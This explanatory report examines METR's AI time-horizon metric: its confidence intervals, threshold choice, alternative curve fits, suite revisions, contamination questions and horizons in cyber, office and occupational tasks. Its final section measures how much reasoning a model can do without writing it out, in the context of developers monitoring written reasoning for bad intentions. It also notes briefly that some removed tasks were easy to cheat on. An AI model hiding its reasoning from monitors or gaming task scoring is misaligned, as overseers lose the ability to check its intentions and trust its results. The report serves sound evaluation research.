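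In 2025, Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and found that the long-run trend hardly changed. The penalty's strength began to affect the estimates for individual models as their horizons approached the longest tasks in the suite, where there was less data to constrain the curve. Even then, the corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was well within the original confidence interval. The correction is a good reason not to give much weight to a difference of two or three hours at that level.

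### Why intervals widen near saturation

A task gives the most information about a system's horizon when the system has about an even chance of completing it. A task that the system passes 98% or 2% of the time provides little information about where the curve crosses 50%. In 2025, the suite had tasks much longer and much shorter than the best models' horizons, but by early 2026 it was running out of the longer ones.

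Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks that take humans more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. That left the five tasks it never solved, and its failed attempts at the others, as evidence of where its ability ended.

In some of the bootstrap's redraws, most of those hard tasks drop out. The curve then declines only slightly across the suite's range of task lengths, and its 50% point lies far beyond the longest task. When the hard tasks come up more often than usual, the horizon shrinks, but many successes on tasks of a few hours limit how far it falls. This makes the interval lopsided. Its lower end, 5.3 hours, is a little under half the estimate, while its upper end, 66 hours, is five and a half times as long as the estimate.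 The suite's longest task takes about 30 hours, so the upper end depends entirely on extending the curve past the data.

Adding long tasks narrows the interval for a while. On the original suite, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was more than four times its estimate. METR reported in January 2026 that the tasks added in its revised suite, TH1.1, reduced this to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the revised suite as nearly saturated.

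METR announced on 8 May 2026, with the result for Claude Mythos Preview, that TH1.1 cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model could well have a true horizon of 40 hours, but this suite could not reliably distinguish it from one with a horizon of 20. Any TH1.1 result above the limit is best read as "probably 16 hours or more", and the ratio of two such results is almost meaningless.

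### Comparing two systems

Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This interval overlaps heavily with the one for Opus 4.6, but METR may still be able to tell the two models apart.

Much of the uncertainty affects both systems in the same way. If METR happened to choose tasks that were unusually easy for their length, every system's horizon would be too high, but comparisons between systems would be much less distorted. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, and described the errors in the models' horizons as highly correlated. They were therefore more confident in the trend than in any single horizon.

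Suppose two systems have horizons of 4 and 8 hours, with overlapping intervals of 2 to 8 hours and 4 to 16 hours. If the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, the second horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 5.3 times the first, so it would be unclear which system was better. If the errors in the logarithms of the two horizons had a correlation of 0.8, the range would be about 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the second system would be clearly ahead.

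METR runs the bootstrap separately for each system, so combining its published intervals cannot produce this tighter range. A paired comparison would use the same redrawn tasks for both systems in every repetition and record the ratio of their horizons.

Individual tasks give a rougher version of the same thing. METR lists six public TH1.1 tasks on which Opus 4.5 scored below 100%. Opus 4.6 scored higher on five of them, including one where the score rose from 0% to 100% and another where it rose from 25% to 100%. Both models scored 0% on the sixth. The list favours Opus 4.6 because it leaves out any task on which Opus 4.5 scored 100% and Opus 4.6 did not. Four of the five improvements were on RE-Bench, so they show progress in one kind of machine learning work more than progress in general.

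Pairing makes the error bars for comparisons only "a bit smaller", according to METR, which sees little point in caring whether a model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### The dispute over 50%

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has objected to the 50% threshold since METR introduced it. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praised the care that went into the tasks and the technical paper but considered the premise flawed. Mythos Preview reached the top of the chart in May 2026, and some forecasters worried that it had broken the measure. Marcus replied that this was true only at an arbitrary 50%. The suite had plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%, and nobody had data on whether progress would continue at 95% or 99%.

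He is right that the suite could have measured a longer 80% horizon. METR's figures imply that Opus 4.6's was about 1 hour 10 minutes, well within the suite's range. But the 80% horizon is calculated from the same h and slope as the 50% horizon, so any error in the slope affects it. METR acknowledges that doing better on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because those successes flatten the curve. A more flexible curve would avoid this, but METR says it has too few tasks to fit many more parameters.

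A 50% threshold has a statistical advantage because the horizon at that level doesn't have to be extrapolated using the slope. The further the threshold is from 50%, the more the horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve. For the example system with a 4-hour horizon, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. That estimate is very unreliable because it assumes the logistic curve is accurate for trivial tasks, where models' occasional failures fit it badly.

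Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take a different benchmark. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, more than the 228 in all of TH1.1. With only 30 tasks, a system that fails 1% of the time would have a 74% chance of passing them all, and one that fails 3% of the time would still have a 40% chance. A tester would need to see about 300 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%. Repeating the same tasks would not help much, because a system would mostly get the same results each time.

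The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no system could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every system's 99% horizon as zero.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 and 204 days, respectively. METR's guess is reasonable, but Marcus is correct that nobody has measured the trend at higher reliability, and the two doubling times are weak evidence about it because they come from the same fitted curves. Even if the horizons grow at a similar rate, their lengths would be very far apart. With a slope of 0.7, a system would need a 50% horizon of about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work, to have a 99% horizon of one hour under the formula.

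## What statistical reanalyses of the same data change

In 2026, METR and several others fitted different statistical models to METR's published results. The estimated doubling time changed little as long as the analysis kept METR's definition of a horizon. Estimates of individual models' horizons changed much more, especially for the strongest models and at success rates above 50%.

### Other curves through the same results

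In a March 2026 METR note, Alexander Barry compares the standard logistic curve with eleven alternatives. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to the choice of curve, because its 12-hour horizon was closest to the upper end of the task suite's range.

Much of the difference arises because failures on very easy tasks flatten the logistic curve. If the curve predicts a 99.9% success rate on a short task and the model passes nine attempts out of ten, the penalty for those ten attempts is about 6.9 points. A shallower curve that predicted 90% would reduce the penalty to 3.3 points. Raising the predicted success rate on a long task from 40% to 50% adds only 0.18 points for each failed attempt. One failure on a very easy task can therefore outweigh about 20 failures on long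 ones.

Barry's alternatives reduce this effect in different ways. One caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, so the penalty for a failure is at most 5.3 points. Another minimises squared errors, which limits the penalty to 1 point. Some drop the fixed shape, for example by averaging the success rates on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

Barry tested which curve predicts best by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each AI system's curve to its other attempts, and comparing the predictions with the results on the missing family. Leaving out single tasks would have made the test too easy, because tasks in the same family are so similar. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the AI systems predicted most accurately, apparently because the data are too noisy to give each system its own slope. Several other curves, including METR's standard one, did about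 equally well.

The shared slope puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours, and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 35 minutes instead of 1 hour 10 minutes. It also makes the 50% horizon about five times the 80% horizon for every system, so both horizons rank systems in the same order. If a model seems unusually reliable for its 50% horizon, that may just be noise in its slope. METR has said it added the 80% horizon partly as an afterthought.

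### Errors in the human times

Barry was least sure about the effect of errors in the human times, which METR's intervals leave out. The estimate that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length comes from tasks that several baseliners completed. The factor of four for researchers' estimates comes from tasks where METR had an estimate and later measured times. Averaging three successful attempts shrinks the factor of three to about 1.8. Tasks with only an estimate have no measured times to average, and they make up most of the longest tasks.

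The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, because tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to be among the longest. Suppose 30 tasks really take 8 hours and 6 really take 24, and METR records a third of each group correctly, a third at three times the true length and a third at one third of it. Twelve tasks then have a recorded time of 24 hours, but ten of them really take 8. A model that can do 8-hour tasks will pass many of these twelve, so its estimated 50% horizon will be too long.

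Errors in recorded task length have the opposite effect on the 80% horizon. When models fail a hard task that METR has recorded as short, the fit counts the result as an unexpected failure on an easy task.

As a simple check, Barry capped all human completion times at 8 hours. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%, but some stayed above 8 hours. The long horizons therefore can't be mainly due to a few tasks with wildly overestimated times.

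Barry also used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which estimates the effect of errors in the human times by adding more error, since nobody can remove the errors already there. Barry added random errors of several sizes, created 200 altered datasets for each size, and recalculated the horizons. If adding as much error as the times already contain makes a horizon 1.5 times as long, removing the original error should divide it by about 1.5. The results for Opus 4.6 were as follows.

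| Success curve | 50% horizon | 50% horizon, adjusted for noise | 80% horizon, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | about 11 h | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic with a shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | about 11 h | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min |

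After the adjustment, the four curves agree on roughly 7 to 8 hours, which is encouraging, but the size of the adjustment is very uncertain. In simulations, the effect of the extra errors ranged from nothing to more than doubling the horizon. Barry could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the adjustment had little effect on the 50% horizon.

SIMEX can also overcorrect. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, applied it to a related quantity and showed that the result depends on how the errors arise. Barry's version assumes that each recorded time is the true time multiplied by a random error, which is plausible for a baseliner's measured time. But if a researcher instead gave every task of a certain kind the typical length for that kind, the true times would scatter around the recorded ones, and the longest recorded times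 would not be exaggerated on average. Adding noise would change the results in the same way in both cases, so the simulation can't be used to determine which kind of error is present.

### Failed attempts and the doubling time

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in human times when estimating both the horizons and the doubling time. This widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If that applies on a logarithmic scale, GPT-5's interval on the original suite, 1 hour 8 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes, would become roughly 1 hour to 5 hours 10 minutes. The change is modest because the choice of tasks already made the intervals wide.

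A timing error shared by all the tasks would matter far more. ErnestScribbler found that a shared error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Such an error could arise if METR's baseliners were consistently faster or slower than the workers a reader has in mind, which is the concern behind much of Witkin's criticism.

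METR leaves out failed human attempts, and accounting for them raised horizons by 28–47%. The true correction may be smaller if, as METR believes, many of those failures had little to do with task difficulty. Barry's noise adjustment lowers horizons by a similar amount, so it is unclear whether METR's horizons for the best models are too long or too short.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of ErnestScribbler's analysis. The systematic error does not affect the doubling time, because it multiplies every horizon by the same factor.

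The doubling time could be biased if stronger baseliners did the harder tasks. The recorded times of those tasks would then be too short compared with the times of easier ones, and progress would have been faster than METR's trend suggests. Suppose the people who timed 8-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who timed 8-minute tasks. The slower group would need 16 hours for the 8-hour tasks. An increase in the horizon from 8 minutes to 8 hours, which looks like 5.9 doublings, would really be 6.9, and a doubling time of seven months would become six. ErnestScribbler has not been able to test for this bias and has asked METR for the necessary data. Witkin suspects a bias in the opposite direction.

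The doubling time is also much less stable when the definition of a horizon changes. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% threshold with the success rate of METR's human baseliners at each task length. A model's horizon is then the longest task length at which it is more reliable than they were. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

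The faster growth could have happened even if models improved no faster than METR thought. Both curves are straight lines when the log odds of success are plotted against the logarithm of human time. People's success falls off more slowly with task length than models' success does, so the lines meet at a narrow angle. A small rise in the model's line therefore moves the crossing point a long way. If the human line were 72% as steep as the model's, the crossing point would move 3.6 times as fast as the 50% horizon, enough to explain the whole difference. The crossing point also depends on how often people failed, and METR considers those failure rates artificially high.

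### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Every logistic analysis of this kind assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Their main model gives each system j an ability α and each task i a difficulty θ:

log odds of success = α_j − β × θ_i

β is a slope that all the systems share. The difficulty of a task has three parts:

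θ_i = f(log human time) + family effect + task effect

The family and task effects allow tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The function f converts human time into average difficulty for AI. METR's model in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian use a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and require only that it never falls. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one for each system, and they predicted no better than the logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian fit a single spline for all 26 systems, so every system's results help determine its shape.

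The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 20 minutes was, on average, barely harder for these systems than one that takes 3 minutes. Increasing a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian found that, at every task length they examined, success rates differed much less between systems with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons than between systems separated by other steps of similar size.

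They did not establish why this stretch is flat. One possible reason is that baseliners often spent much of their time on these short tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This makes a task take longer for a person without making it much harder for a model.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their predictions on task families left out of the fit. They used twelve scores, which differed in how they measured errors and how much weight they gave large families. Their main model beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all twelve, and so did a simpler version whose only change was to replace the straight line with the spline. The shared-slope curve beat METR's standard curve on eleven.

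Much of the improvement came from six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The reanalysis therefore changes the estimates for older systems more than those for the latest ones. It casts particular doubt on comparisons between models with horizons of a few minutes.

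After rescaling, the abilities estimated by the new statistical model matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the new model's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on its tasks even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian would not call such a measure of ability a time horizon, because it no longer gives the length of task that a system completes half the time.

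They also warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty may change again beyond 30 hours. If longer tasks stopped getting harder beyond that point, a small improvement in ability could add weeks to a horizon. If difficulty rose steeply, a large improvement might add only a few hours. Existing data can't show which is more likely.

Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also affect the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, models these differences and concludes that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. A system may be 80% reliable on a four-hour task of typical difficulty but much less reliable on a randomly chosen four-hour task, because some are far harder.

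However, METR fits its curve to success rates across all the tasks in its suite, including the unusually hard ones. Nguyen and Fithian's model also allows for differences in difficulty, but it then averages over them and gives the strongest systems nearly the same curves as METR's simpler method. The factor of ten therefore seems to reflect the difference between reliability on a typical task and reliability on a random one, more than an error of that size in METR's figures.

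### Half-lives and the risk of failing partway

Some reanalyses also try to infer how agents fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. It would be constant if a task were a long series of steps, each with a small chance of a mistake the agent couldn't recover from.

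The 50% horizon would then be a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it would have to succeed on both days. Doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon.

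Ord's constant-hazard curve fitted the data of Kwa and colleagues about as well as METR's curve did, using one parameter rather than two, although Ord did not test this formally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, reasonably close to the third that Ord's curve predicts. Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, compared with a predicted 6% or so at 12 hours.

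Analysts then tried the Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for whether the hazard rises or falls:

probability of success = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here t is the human time and s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as t increases if κ is below 1. Zhao reports that fits from January 2026 gave κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord withdrew the constant half-life in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that the hazard falls systematically during a task.

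The choice of curve has little effect on estimates near the 50% horizon but a large effect far from it. The formulas give the following results for a system with a 50% horizon of 4 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success rate at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 77 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull with κ = 0.7 | 48 minutes | 34 seconds | 16% |
| METR's logistic with a slope of 0.7 | 33 minutes | 20 seconds | 27% |

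The constant-hazard model and METR's curve give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of ten. Any forecast of when agents will be reliable enough to work unchecked therefore depends heavily on which of the two is used, and data near the 50% point can't settle that choice.

The Weibull fits also do not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard within each task. Its overall success rate is 73% at 30 minutes, 58% at one hour, 45% at two hours and 36% at four. With a single half-life, a success rate of 73% at 30 minutes would fall to 53%, 28% and 8% at the same longer lengths. The combined hazard appears to fall only because the successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easier group. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote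 to the 2025 paper.

Zhao proved in November 2026 that this problem affects horizon curves in general. Any logistic curve of METR's type with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, if some tasks are harder than others. The same curve could also come from tasks whose hazard rises, so even perfect measurements of it could not rule out either possibility. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, and a Weibull fit still returned a κ of 0.53.

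Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same risk of failure as one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind, so the horizon at which an agent succeeds twice in a row is half its ordinary horizon. It is less than half if the hazard falls during a task, and more than half if the hazard rises.

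Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the original data release, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. GPT-5's horizon for two successes was about 81% of its ordinary horizon (interval 69% to 92%). For this result, Zhao compared only attempts from separate batches, because a shared technical fault could make attempts fail together.

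The evidence from the revised suite is weaker. Only three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way showed a rising hazard. When Zhao used all pairs of attempts but only the tasks that METR had timed with baseliners, none of the ten leading models showed one. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which METR's data can't confirm.

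Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. Errors might build up as an agent works, making it more likely to fail the longer it continues. Or a task that takes a person twice as long might be more than twice as hard for the agent from the start. To tell these apart, researchers would need to run agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

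## How the choice of tasks moves the estimate

A horizon measures a system's performance on a particular mix of tasks, so changing the mix changes what is being measured. Suppose an AI system has a 50% horizon of 8 hours on programming tasks and 30 minutes on tasks that involve clicking through office software, with a slope of 0.7 on both. On a suite split evenly between the two, its success rate falls to 50% at 2 hours. If three-quarters of the tasks are programming, its success rate falls to 50% at about 4 hours 20 minutes. Both figures are correct for their own mix. Adding more tasks in the same proportions would narrow the confidence interval around each figure but would not bring the two closer together.

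### The January 2026 revision

METR's move from TH1 to TH1.1 is close to a natural experiment, because it changed the task suite while the models stayed the same. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or the human time of 53 others, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. All the new tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. Most of the tasks that METR removed or rewrote were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

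METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models and gave a direct comparison for seven. The horizons below are in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
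| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

Six of the seven new estimates lie within the old intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Its large drop may be related to Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly changes with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a few extra failures can move the 50% point a long way.

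The individual changes look modest, but the horizons of both early models fell and those of all five later models rose, which makes the trend steeper. On TH1, GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is 4.7 doublings in 29 months, or one every 6.2 months. On TH1.1, it was 61 times as long, or one doubling every 4.9 months. METR's fitted doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for models since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not rerun the pre-2023 models and used their old horizons in both trends.

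The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the original 170 tasks were still in the suite. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts the change in what the suite measures.

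METR also changed the software that runs the evaluations, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, it ran some models on both Vivaria and Inspect. With the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect, and GPT-4o also did significantly better on Vivaria. With the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect. The new tasks therefore lengthened o3's horizon on both, and by more than switching to Inspect shortened it with the old tasks.

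The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise, as the narrower interval for Opus 4.5 shows. The interval narrowed because the sample of tasks was larger. It does not reflect errors in the human completion times, which METR had estimated rather than measured for most of the long tasks.

### How few tasks decide a frontier result

In 2025, the best models' horizons were between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks of that length in the original suite and argues that these are too few to support views about AI timelines or the quality of an individual model. This slightly overstates the problem, because results on tasks of other lengths also affect the curve, but the tasks near a system's horizon affect it most.

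The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 depends heavily on a small share of the tasks. Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 34 are public, including all five from RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour machine learning projects. In the March 2026 note for METR, Barry recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, some up and some down, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

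The RE-Bench tasks account for almost all of the drop. Opus 4.6 scored at least 86% on each of the four that Opus 4.5 had not fully solved. These tasks each count as eight hours long, so high scores on them keep the curve high in a range where the suite has few other tasks.

One possible reason is contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data. The public versions come with a request not to train on them, but a developer might miss copies elsewhere on the internet. When METR asked Anthropic, it said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material.

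The model may also just be good at this kind of work. RE-Bench tasks ask for the best possible score on some measure, such as a program's speed, and Opus 4.6 did particularly well on similar optimisation tasks in Anthropic's own tests. Barry suspects the episode mainly shows that a few tasks can strongly affect a result and make it noisy.

The public tasks cannot show whether Opus 4.6 had seen public solutions in training. If it had, it should also have improved on the 28 public tasks from HCAST, but Opus 4.5 had already scored 100% on 26 of those. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the other two, and Opus 4.6 scored 83% on one and 0% on the other. New, unpublished optimisation tasks would be a much better test. Until someone runs that test, a real strength in optimisation seems the most likely explanation, since it fits both Anthropic's answer and the results on other tasks.

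Leaving out the public tasks removes all of RE-Bench, which contains most of the open-ended machine learning research in the suite. The resulting estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes is therefore the horizon for a different mix of work, and it would not be a corrected value of the 12-hour figure even if contamination were certain.

The effects of reasonable choices can also add up. Using only private tasks and adjusting for noise in the human times, Barry estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes with four different success curves. These estimates are less than half the published one and at the bottom of its confidence interval.

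### Horizons in other kinds of work

Testing models on other kinds of work changes the estimated horizon far more than any revision of METR's suite has. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks from published scores. On science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that required operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance software doubled about every 20 months, with METR counting an hour without human intervention as success at a one-hour task.

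These figures are rough. For competitive programming, the human times came from a rule of thumb of 8, 20 or 40 minutes per problem, and for one mathematics benchmark they came from a METR researcher's own attempts at 28 questions. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed that the success curve had the same slope as on its own task suite. The figures are still good enough to show a gap as large as the one for computer use.

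In some areas, a task's length is only weakly related to its difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these results gives a figure of more than 1,000 minutes, which METR did not treat as a time horizon because a question about a long video often takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. METR found a similar problem with freelance programming jobs, where o1's success rate did not depend significantly on how much a job paid.

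#### Cybersecurity

AISI has built a suite of cybersecurity tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. On TH1, METR measured a 50% horizon of 122 minutes for the same model. A 50% horizon of that length usually corresponds to an 80% horizon of 20 to 30 minutes, so the two suites give roughly similar estimates.

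AISI's estimate of the doubling time was less stable, falling from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI could not tell how quickly the model's success rate would fall on longer tasks.

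AISI could get a usable estimate for these models only by limiting them to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Without the limit, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. In other tests, AISI found that raising the token limit lengthened the estimated horizons considerably. A horizon therefore depends on the resources the model gets as well as on the tasks.

The research firm Lyptus Research applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity with the help of ten professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a 50% horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6, a quarter of METR's figure. Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task, while METR has allowed other models up to 32 million, so some of the gap may come from the token budget and some from the choice of tasks.

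#### Office software

AI agents are still weak at longer computer-use tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests agents on 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. To file a travel expense claim, for example, an agent must collect receipts from an inbox, check them against bank charges, find an employee number in an old report and react to an email that arrives while it is working.

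| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% |

Neither model comes near 50% in any row, so this benchmark shows only that their 50% horizons must be well under 45 minutes. METR had estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6, which came before Opus 4.7, at 12 hours.

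Strict scoring explains part of the difference. A job has 27 checkpoints on average, and the agent must pass every one to complete the job. With partial credit, both models earned about 49% of the available points. The designers also looked for workflows with complications such as conflicting records and missing information, so the jobs may be harder than typical office work of the same length. The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they look, because a model with a true success rate of 16% would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 17 tasks.

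#### Written tasks from many occupations

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found almost the opposite pattern. It tested 41 models on about 12,000 examples of written tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. Workers with experience in the job estimated how long each task would take a person and rated the models' answers. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits, and 60% of answers met that standard.

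Task length had surprisingly little effect on success. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log odds of success by 0.27, which reduces a 60% success rate by only 6.6 percentage points. When Mertens and colleagues ran the same kind of regression on METR's data, the log odds fell by 1.08. METR's curves for individual models are steeper still, with a fall of around 2 for the same tenfold increase, because combining weak and strong models flattens the overall curve.

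Because the curve is so flat, a 50% horizon depends almost entirely on the standard for success. If answers only have to be minimally sufficient, the curve fitted to all the models together crosses 50% at about 100 hours. If the same answers have to be at least as good as an average worker's, it crosses at 2.6 hours, and if they have to be better, at a fifth of a second.

Doubling times mislead for the same reason. In this study, the length of task the best models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend. Yet their success rate at any given length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. When the success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a small rise in it greatly increases the task length at which it crosses 50%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in the success rate.

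They tested some explanations for the difference from METR. METR's suite has many tasks of a few seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones changed its slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. They suspect the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and their own tasks often don't.

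The format of the test is a more likely reason for the flat curve than the subject matter. Computing and mathematical occupations had a slope of 0.29, about the same as the rest, so subject matter cannot be the main reason. The computing and mathematical tasks took people 20 hours on average, but the models answered in at most 700 words, from a prompt that had to contain all the relevant information. Much of a person's 20 hours may go into finding that information, or into building something that a 700-word answer can only describe. If so, the long tasks in the survey were easier for the models than their human times suggest, and the flat curve is weak evidence of whether agents can complete long projects.

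### Horizons without written reasoning

Leading models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, so safety researchers want to know how much a model can work out without writing its reasoning down. Researchers tested GPT-6 Astra this way on 37 benchmarks of mostly short questions, and they think its 50% horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The comparable figure for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes.

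The estimate for Astra depends heavily on imaginary benchmarks that the researchers added to the data. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the real benchmarks, so it failed too few tasks to show where its ability ended. A standard fit to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The middle estimate was about an hour with one imaginary benchmark and 16 minutes with twenty.

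It is reasonable to assume that a model will fail at 96-hour problems if it cannot write anything down. The low estimates rely on Astra failing every two-hour problem, which is much less clear. The range of 15 to 40 minutes is best treated as an informed guess.

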